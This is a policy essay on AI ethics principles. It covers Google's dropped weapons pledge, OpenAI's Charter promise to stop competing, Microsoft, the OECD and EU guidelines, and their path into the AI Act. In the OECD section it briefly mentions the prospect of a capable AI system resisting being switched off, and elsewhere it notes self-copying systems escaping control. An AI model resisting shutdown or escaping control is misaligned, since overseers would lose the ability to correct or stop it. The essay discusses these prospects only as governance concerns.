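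Google's explanation came in a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. They wrote that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. They also argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). This is a serious argument, since a democracy whose best AI companies refuse defence work may be weaker against a country whose companies accept it. But it supports working with democratic armies under stated limits at least as well as it supports having no list. It also does not explain why Google removed the clause on surveillance that violates international norms.

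The post did not draw attention to the deletion, but many journalists noticed it, as Bicheno (2025) remarked in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*. Bloomberg spotted it first, using screenshots of the old page, according to a TechCrunch report that Werdmuller (2025) quotes in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. EPIC, an American privacy group, accused the company in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) of breaking a promise made in response to the Maven protest. Fortune noted in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before.

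The main consequence of the repeal for Google was bad press. Staff complained, but there was no wave of resignations like the one in 2018. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI platform for military personnel. The principles' defenders can fairly say that Google wrote in the 2018 text that the list might evolve. The repeal was therefore not a breach, and no customer or court had grounds to object.

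The repeal is also weaker evidence about Google's safety work than about its customers, since a company can test its models more thoroughly while selling them to more armies. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, noted in *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* (2025) that the revision came with a progress report on how Google evaluates risk. The methods included red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and input from independent experts.

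### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter contains the most demanding promise in any company text of the period. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about late-stage development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

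The clause is hard to test even with a numerical threshold. Suppose that OpenAI's staff gave a rival a 55% chance of success within two years and their own company 60%. The rival would have passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could argue that the rival was not going to get there first. Laboratories tend to know their own unreleased work better than their competitors', so several could each believe they were ahead, and none would step aside. OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival shared its values and took safety seriously. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 after disagreements that included safety and founded Anthropic the following year, so the two companies are unlikely to agree easily on which is safer.

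The clause is also in tension with OpenAI's promise elsewhere in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", because helping a single leading project would end the race by putting the technology in fewer hands. The Charter gives neither commitment priority.

Despite these gaps, OpenAI presented the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), listing it among the features of its structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Another feature was a cap on shareholders' returns, so that nobody would be tempted to pursue unlimited profit by releasing something dangerous.

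The directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company were best placed to notice a breach, and in November 2023 they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported that they then asked Amodei to replace him and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined both. Nothing in the reporting indicates that the directors were acting on the clause, although it describes something close to a merger with a safety-minded rival. Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) described his reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments. At the least, it showed that directors who tried to override the company's commercial leadership would face a revolt by its staff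 and its main investor.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally expected to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The restructuring removed the cap on returns, one of the safeguards OpenAI had advertised in 2023.

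Critics often cite OpenAI's mission statement as further evidence of drift. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the change to the 2024 version, which had shrunk to a single sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which did not contain "safely" either. But the Charter also made commitments on safety, and what happened to those commitments matters more than the wording of the mission.

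### What became of the clause

On 26 April 2026 Altman published a new set of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to stop competing and assist. The nearest equivalent in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further with its work. This expectation does not commit the company to give anything up, and it sets no threshold.

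Euronews (2026) noticed the omission by the next day and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website in June. But that month OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guided its work, and linked to the new principles. A reader could reasonably conclude either that the old promise no longer applied or that it remained in force.

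One of the new principles makes this ambiguity harder to defend. Under adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet the same document dropped or sidelined the company's most striking commitment without mentioning it. On his personal blog that month, according to Euronews, Altman had compared artificial general intelligence to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody would hold the ring. That is a real objection to giving one project the lead, and it might have justified the change if he had connected the two.

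Altman's later statements show how he thought about racing once the danger seemed close. On 11 September 2026, he told *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that he did not think capabilities could be pushed much further without more progress on monitoring and alignment (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The next day, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin 2026) reported that OpenAI would match the commitment. Within days, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

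Under the Charter's clause, OpenAI alone would have conceded the race, whereas under these plans everyone would slow together and nobody would lose their place. In October, Altman described three possible routes to safe AI to his staff, in a talk first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). He favoured an international agency that would enforce safety standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Another route was to merge the leading laboratories or channel their work through one body. According to a summary of the report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (龙, 2026), Altman acknowledged that both routes needed large-scale coordination, and said that for now OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors.

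The clause requires OpenAI to yield to a competitor. Altman might answer that the clause's conditions had not been met, and an outsider could not prove otherwise without OpenAI's estimates of how close each laboratory was.

The law had also become an obstacle. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought under the main American antitrust statute against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI development, and they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case was not about the Charter, but a firm that stopped competing to help its closest rival could expect a similar suit. Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well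 as a commercial one, to keep such promises vague. Altman nevertheless continued to speak publicly about coordination. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards before each step up.

The most ambitious attempt by an outsider to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit origins failed. Musk, who had co-founded and funded OpenAI, sued for $150 billion over its move away from those origins. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury rejected his claims in May 2026, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and Musk said he would appeal. The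 verdict does not settle whether anyone could enforce the Charter, but it gives others little encouragement to try.

### Microsoft and the Partnership on AI

Microsoft's six principles of 2018 were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each names a quality a system should have, but none rules out a customer or a use. An outsider who found a biased Microsoft product could correctly argue that it was unfair, and the company could correctly reply that it was working on the problem.

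In February 2019, a group of Microsoft employees protested against a contract worth about $480 million to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, publish a policy against developing weapons, and appoint an external ethics board. Microsoft's principles had no list of prohibited uses for the employees to cite, so they had to ask for much the same policy as the Maven protesters. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. Microsoft kept the contract and did not have to change its principles to do so.

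Microsoft's terms of service did constrain the company later. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services, citing a rule in those terms against the mass surveillance of civilians. The rule was specific, journalists had found evidence that a customer was breaking it, and Microsoft could enforce it by switching off an account, which is easier than enforcing a rule against itself.

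Of the four texts, the Partnership on AI's 2016 tenets constrained companies the least. Most begin with phrases such as "we will seek to" or "striving to", so a member could fail to achieve their aims and still comply. The firmest commits members to opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, which is a weaker commitment than refusing to build it. The partnership had no procedure for publicly judging a member against the tenets. A dissatisfied member could do little more than leave, which penalized the member itself. When the digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, it said it had not found that the partnership had changed member companies' attitudes.

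### Cheap promises and useful ones

On a pessimistic reading of this record, companies keep their principles only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Google gave up a small contract when thousands of employees objected, withdrew from a large one that it would probably have lost, and dropped its list once defence work looked more attractive and its staff seemed less threatening. OpenAI's promise required no sacrifice in 2018, when artificial general intelligence seemed remote. By 2026 the company had strong rivals and investors expecting a return, and was no longer repeating the promise. Critics would call this ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to win a good reputation or hold off regulation without changing conduct.

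The pattern fits, but two companies are a small sample, and the executives may have changed their minds for the reasons they gave. Those reasons also favoured their business, so it is hard to tell whether they were sincere. Better evidence would be a case where a company kept a principle even though doing so lost it a lot of money. Google's refusal to sell general-purpose facial recognition may be one, since its competitors were already in that market, but nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it gave up. The refusal also shows that the principles, or the review process that came with them, did sometimes affect what Google sold.

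On the more favourable reading, a public text is valuable for what other people can do with it. DeepMind's staff could quote Google's principles in 2024. Journalists could compare two versions of the page in 2025 and report exactly what Google had removed, and Euronews could do the same with OpenAI. Nobody could write that story about Microsoft, because it had promised less and so had less to remove. If more people had read the 2018 texts closely, they might also have pressed for definitions while the companies were still eager to please.

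Neither exposure changed the outcome. Google did not restore its list, and OpenAI did not restate its promise. Publicity helped people who already had some power over a company, and Google's staff had more power in 2018 than in 2025. The favourable reading is therefore right about what the texts made possible, but the pessimistic one better describes how the companies behaved.

By contrast, the attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. One required the foundation to appoint, within a year, another director who did not also sit on the board of the business. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The critics who run the *OpenAI Report Card* website complained that nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards, and judged that OpenAI had met the minimum but not the intent. They could make that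 judgment because the condition specified a number and a date, and OpenAI complied because a state official could take it to court.

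## Did the OECD and EU principles change any law?

Governments can turn principles into law and companies and conferences cannot, so the principles with the best chance of changing the law were those that governments adopted or commissioned. The two main examples are the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019 and the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission and published a month earlier. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. Much of the Act's list of requirements for developers of high-risk systems came from the expert group, though the EU would probably have regulated AI without it.

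### How governments agreed on the OECD text

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to form an expert group on trustworthy AI. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, the technical community and universities. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee's government delegates then drew up a recommendation from the experts' final paper and approved it in mid-March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, making 42 countries.

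In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. They supported the OECD's principles for those who build and run AI, but only took note of its recommendations to governments. China and Russia could therefore endorse the idea that AI should respect democratic values without accepting any advice about their own policies.

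### What adherence requires of a state

The five principles apply mainly to "AI actors", the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems. They should try to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality, and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. Their systems should be robust, secure and safe. They should also be accountable, which includes keeping data and decisions traceable and managing risks throughout a system's life.

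The five recommendations to governments are to invest in AI research, support the computing infrastructure and data sharing that AI needs, adopt policies that help systems move from research into use, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. Much of this promotes AI. For example, governments should "consider" long-term public investment and should review their regulations to encourage innovation and competition. A country could follow all five recommendations without passing a law that restricts AI developers.

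The OECD can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but it issued the AI principles as soft law. A government that ignores them risks neither a lawsuit nor a fine. The strictest procedural duty is on the OECD's own committee, which had to report on implementation within five years. Under the current text, it must report again within five years of the latest revision and then once every ten years.

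### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This wording fitted chatbots poorly. Developers train a large language model on text and human ratings without writing down all of its objectives, and its main output is text, which the definition did not mention.

The OECD changed the definition on 8 November 2023. Under the new wording, an AI system pursues "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives" how to generate outputs, which may include content. The OECD also added that some systems keep changing after deployment. It explained that the definition typically covers both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, in which a system draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded.

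On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the OECD principles, adding passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. The change closest to the AI safety community's concerns is a new clause that calls for mechanisms to safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

The words "undesired behaviour" cover a system that ignores its operator's instructions, even if it has not yet hurt anyone. But the mechanisms need to exist only "as appropriate", and the clause leaves open who must build them. It also does not address the case that worries safety researchers most, in which a capable system resists being switched off.

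### How the definition spread into law

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act copies the OECD's 2023 definition of AI almost word for word. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the OECD expected this. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act a month after the OECD revised its definition. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used nearly identical words in its 2024 convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it.

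American federal law contains an older version of the OECD's definition of AI than European law does, because Congress copied it before the OECD changed it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021, repeats the phrase about human-defined objectives and adds a description of how AI systems work that closely follows the OECD experts' own. The act organises federal research and imposes no safety duties on companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, uses the newer wording, but a threshold of computing power determines which developers it covers.

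A shared definition has legal effects because it determines which software a law covers. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI using a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods. The final Act replaced the list with a test of whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, which makes it easier to exclude simple programs that only follow rules written by people. The OECD therefore probably influenced which systems the Act covers. But a definition imposes no duties, and legislators would have written their own if the OECD's hadn't existed.

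The OECD principles also resemble several duties in the AI Act:

| OECD text | Article of the AI Act | What the Act requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of an AI system (2023) | 3 | Nothing in itself, but it sets the Act's scope |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (2019) | 50 | Providers must design systems so that people know, unless it is obvious |
| Let people challenge a result (2019) | 86 | Deployers must explain some decisions based on high-risk systems |
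| Keep data and decisions traceable (2019) | 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically |
| Manage risks at every stage (2019) | 9 | Providers of high-risk systems must run a documented risk management process |
| Be able to override a system (2024) | 14 | Human overseers must be able to stop a high-risk system |

Only the definition is clearly a copy. The duties have several possible sources, including the EU's own guidelines and older product safety laws. The Commission proposed a "stop" button in April 2021, three years before the OECD added its override clause, so the OECD may have been catching up with legislation that many of its members were already writing. A resemblance between a principle and a law therefore does not show which one influenced the other.

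### How the OECD measured its own success

In April 2024 the OECD published the five-year review it had promised, concluding that governments were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained a useful reference for national policy (OECD, 2024).

The main evidence was a database of AI policies, which the OECD compiles through a twice-yearly structured survey of official contacts in 70 jurisdictions. By January 2024 the contacts had reported 1,020 initiatives, of which 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that had adhered to the principles by then. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 adherents had one by the time of the review. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported using the principles in their strategies, and Britain and Israel based their own non-binding principles on them.

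These numbers count government initiatives whether or not they had any detectable effect, and governments choose what to report about themselves. More than 200 initiatives came under the recommendation on skills and jobs, including Italy's national doctoral programme in AI, which a country might well fund without OECD advice. The review also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example of adherents' regulatory work, but President Trump revoked it nine months after the review appeared.

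The OECD's totals work out to about 18 reported initiatives per adherent and about seven for each of the other jurisdictions. Adherence may not explain the difference, because adherents are mostly rich countries with large administrations and close ties to the OECD, and would probably have had more to report anyway. A better test would compare similar countries that adhered at different times and check whether their laws, or the conduct of their companies, changed afterwards.

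The OECD also sent governments a questionnaire. Its chart of the main opportunities of advanced AI is based on 17 replies and its chart of the main risks on seven, too few to represent 46 countries. The written answers are more informative because some governments admitted weaknesses in principles they had endorsed. Their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures. Several thought the principles insufficient without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether they were effective, especially for the most advanced systems.

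### The EU's red lines

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Smuha (2019), *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written by the group's coordinator, Nathalie Smuha, explains that the group was to draft ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments. Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, was one of only four philosophers among its 52 members. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society in the slides for a talk at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), *AI at the service of society*.

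Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that after several workshops their list included autonomous weapons research, scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, gave a similar account and named the head of DigitalEurope, a lobby group for technology companies, who declined to comment.

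The AI HLEG had begun softening Metzinger's items before the public saw them. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published for consultation in December 2018, listed them as "critical concerns" and noted that members had not agreed on how serious they were. The draft kept one firm prohibition, stating in a passage on citizens' rights that governments should never systematically score citizens. Elsewhere it accepted some forms of scoring if citizens could see how they worked and, ideally, opt out.

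The group received more than 500 comments on its draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and published the final version on 8 April 2019. Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers, noted that the final version still listed facial recognition, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as risks, and required any scoring system to be transparent and open to challenge. A company that wanted to sell a scoring system could therefore read the guidelines as conditions to meet.

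Metzinger may be biased, since he lost the argument, but Pachl supports his account and the wording of the published texts fits it. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a company, so the dispute was not simply between ethicists and industry. Metzinger's own slides also acknowledge that the guidelines still allowed for situations in which no trade-off would be ethically acceptable. However, the group did not agree on which uses of AI fell into that category. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. He thought that only the next Commission, due to take office later that year, could realistically draw convincing red lines.

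That Commission proposed the AI Act, which treated Metzinger's four items very differently:

| Proposed red line | Guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons research | A concern | Exempts systems used only for military purposes |
| Scoring of citizens | A concern, with conditions | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | A concern | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
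| AI in disguise | People should be told | Providers must make sure that people are told |

Two of the four became at least partial prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. Providers or users who break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Industry's victory in the guidelines did not determine the law, because the European Parliament and national governments wrote the final text and companies had no vote. The restrictions on facial recognition have significant exceptions, though. With authorisation, police may use live identification to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks, and find suspects in serious crimes.

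### What happened to concerns about advanced AI

The December draft also had a passage on "potential longer-term concerns", such as artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. A footnote argued, as AI safety researchers had, that a system that redesigned itself might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The group considered such events very unlikely but potentially very harmful, and recommended research to reduce the uncertainty. The draft described the passage as "highly controversial" among the members.

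Academics were among those who opposed the section on long-term concerns. Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The published guidelines kept a short paragraph recommending regular reassessment of long-term concerns, and moved the examples to a footnote with a note that many members considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta therefore slightly overstate the change when they write that the section disappeared completely.

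Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, said in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final guidelines. He endorsed Metzinger's complaint that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed".

The AI safety community had a seat on the group through Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Asilomar conference. CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published* records him as one of the 52 members. The Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* page lists him as a co-founder of both CSER and the institute, and a donor to other organisations that work on catastrophic risk. Neither page describes what he argued for, so crediting him with the longer-term passage or blaming him for its loss would be a guess. The safety researchers had enough people at Asilomar to block any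 principle they disliked, but in Brussels they were a small minority in a group that needed a consensus, and their opponents could threaten to walk out.

The safety researchers Avin and Belfield gave public advice in *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*. The submission drew on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI and did not mention superintelligence. It proposed practical methods such as red teaming, protection for whistleblowers, and risk assessment before sensitive research is published. It also suggested that governments might, where appropriate, monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, as they already monitor nuclear material.

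Avin and Belfield also wanted robustness and safety to remain separate requirements, but the group merged them when it cut its list from ten to seven. The final guidelines did list red teaming as a method to consider. The AI Act later made adversarial testing compulsory for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Act's preamble also mentions systems that copy themselves and problems of control related to alignment with human intent.

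The kind of concern that the group had put in a footnote in 2019 was part of EU law five years later. The guidelines did little to bring this about. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, when ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made powerful general models hard to ignore. The earlier submission may have helped familiarise officials with the methods, but it does not explain why the rules were added when they were.

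### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The group's other requirements entered the law more directly. When the Commission proposed the Act, it said it had derived the obligations for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out in a pilot. The Act's preamble also cites the guidelines and lists their seven principles.

Most of the seven requirements have counterparts among the AI Act's binding duties. Human agency and oversight corresponds to Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them. Technical robustness and safety corresponds to Article 15, and data governance to Article 10, which also covers part of the fairness requirement by making providers examine their data for harmful bias. Transparency and accountability correspond to duties to keep records, write instructions and document compliance.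 The Act covers societal and environmental well-being least, leaving it mostly to voluntary codes of conduct. The binding duties have not yet taken effect for high-risk systems.

Unlike the guidelines, the AI Act specifies who must act, what they must document, which systems count as high-risk, and which authorities can punish violations. The guidelines were meant for all AI systems, but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk ones.

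### The case that the law would have come anyway

European institutions were moving towards legislation before either set of principles existed. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. The EU's data protection regulation, which applied from May 2018, already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. On 17 May 2019, five days before the OECD adopted its text, foreign ministers of the Council of Europe agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Ó Fathaigh 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). That decision led to the Council's 2024 convention on AI. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president.

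Much of the AI Act's design also came from product law. Manufacturers of medical devices already had to manage risks, keep technical files and pass a conformity assessment before putting a product on the European market, and the AI Act applies the same method to software. The Commission could have taken many of the duties from product law even without the ethics guidelines.

The guidelines may have delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear that the guidelines would not be ready in time. Metzinger argued that companies supported such debates in order to delay legislation, a practice he called ethics washing. Even after the guidelines were finished, it was unclear how much notice the Commission would take of them. When it published its plans for regulation in a White Paper in February 2020, two ethicists from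 the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that it had failed to listen to its own experts.

But the Commission had strong reasons to use work it had already commissioned. By 2021 it had a list of requirements that companies, academics and consumer groups had negotiated and hundreds of organisations had tried to apply. Product law had no ready-made rules on bias in training data or on telling people that they are talking to a machine. The guidelines are a more likely source for those rules, although data protection and discrimination law dealt with related problems. The Commission's statement that it derived the duties from the guidelines is also some evidence, though after two years of consulting experts it had an interest in saying that it used their work.

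The guidelines' most likely effect was therefore on what the Act required of high-risk systems. The decision to legislate had other causes. The OECD's contribution was narrower but easier to prove, because lawmakers in Brussels, Strasbourg and Washington used its wording. There is no strong case that either text led to a law that would not otherwise exist.

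## What did AI safety researchers make of principles at the time?

AI safety researchers disagreed about what the principles published by companies and governments were good for. Few of them worked on policy. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that his group had almost a dozen people and was still working out which problems were most important and tractable. The views on record therefore come from a handful of people, several of whom worked together.

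### Waiting until the strategy was clear

In September 2017, Carrick Flynn, who managed the institute's AI strategy programme, argued in a personal capacity for holding back on policy proposals. He wrote that good policy depended on strategic questions that researchers did not yet know how to frame, such as how AI would develop and how to calm an arms race. Without answers, he argued, nobody could say whether a national AI laboratory, strict liability for accidents or looser intellectual property law would make the world safer. Flynn reported a "wide consensus" in the community that, apart from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to propose concrete policy yet.

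Flynn's main reason was path dependence, the tendency of early policy choices to be hard to reverse. People who have recently lobbied for a law can rarely get legislators to pass its exact opposite, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. If researchers had campaigned in 2017 for a law making laboratories publish all their work, and had then concluded that openness helps reckless groups catch up, they would have had to campaign against the law they had won. Flynn thought mistakes of this kind were likely because ordinary rules of thumb might not apply. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and competition law might do harm in this field and that greater corporate concentration might do good.

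Flynn's three robust recommendations to governments were to fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. All three have counterparts in the Asilomar list. On this view, vague principles could look safe because they state a goal and leave the means open. A government that promised to avoid an arms race could later choose inspections, a treaty or a joint laboratory without breaking that promise.

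He also tentatively suggested a fourth, that governments should fund joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, a colleague at the institute, objected that large new projects might leak information and politicise the issue. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who allowed inspections. The two had the same goal but disagreed once one of them specified who should do what.

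Flynn's report of a consensus on waiting is fairly good evidence that one existed. He showed drafts to a dozen people, including Dafoe and Brundage, and none of the disagreements he recorded in endnotes was about that consensus. But the post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", so it shows what he believed in 2017, not what he believes today.

One reader replied that waiting creates path dependence too. China had just published a national AI strategy, think tanks in Washington were hiring, and officials would make policy with or without advice from people worried about catastrophe. If those people spoke to officials first, they could lead them to think of AI as a safety problem before others presented it as a military advantage. Principles partly resolved this dilemma by giving researchers something to say to officials before the researchers had a policy to recommend.

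Brundage saw principles as an early stage of the work. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, that the Asilomar list was a good step towards a shared understanding of the need to avoid arms races. But he saw a gap between such abstract statements and action, since it was unclear how any individual could stop an arms race. He compared AI policy with technical safety research a few years earlier, when people could describe the problem but had no research agenda.

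Brundage wanted proposals that developers would have a selfish reason to accept. As an example, which he stressed was not fully worked out, he suggested giving developers the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they submitted to safety monitoring. Such an arrangement would make carelessness work against a laboratory's interests, whereas principles call for care even when carelessness would benefit the laboratory.

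Dafoe and Flynn had also written a list of their own with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the institute's director. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) set out qualities to look for in any policy for a world approaching superintelligence. They tried not to take sides between political ideologies. For example, they asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight a person already gives to economic equality, rather than how much equality a government should seek. They acknowledged that turning these qualities into concrete policy options would need further work.

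### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Other arguments gave principles a more important role. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had proposed a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely supported ethical ideals. The last of the Asilomar principles is almost the same. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought that cooperation should start early because nobody yet knew who would gain most from it. But a large joint project was hard to start while few people took the subject seriously, so a shared principle might be the right amount of cooperation for the time.

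Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who took part in the Asilomar discussions, made the same argument in *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017) and credited it to Bostrom. He compared the situation to the "veil of ignorance", an idea from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi that rules are fair if people would choose them without knowing their own position in society. In 2017 no firm or country knew whether it would be first to build very powerful AI. Greene thought the principles were most valuable for creating an expectation "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

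An example shows why the timing matters. Suppose two laboratories have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, and each values money at its square root, so every extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the winner keeps everything, each laboratory has an even chance of a value of 10 or 0, an average of 5. If they agree beforehand that the winner will keep 64 and hand over 36, each has an even chance of 8 or 6, an average of 7, so both should sign. But once one of them has won, it has a reason to break the agreement, because keeping it lowers the winner's value from 10 to 8.

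Dafoe made a similar argument in his 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*. He wanted to build the principles and mechanisms that the world would need later into governance arrangements early, "when the stakes are relatively low". He thought people might agree now to share future wealth because they care less about distant wealth, value each extra unit less, and do not know who will have it. He called the Asilomar principles "broadly appealing" and cited them as one statement of values that different groups might agree on.

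An early promise may not hold once somebody wants to break it. Greene acknowledged that the principles were not legally binding and hoped that a culture and institutions would grow up around them. In Dafoe's account, a norm requires the parties to have a rough mutual understanding of which observable actions are unacceptable and what sanctions will follow. The common good principle specifies neither, so by his definition it was at most the beginning of a norm. Dafoe also warned that norms tend to be crude and are often inadequate.

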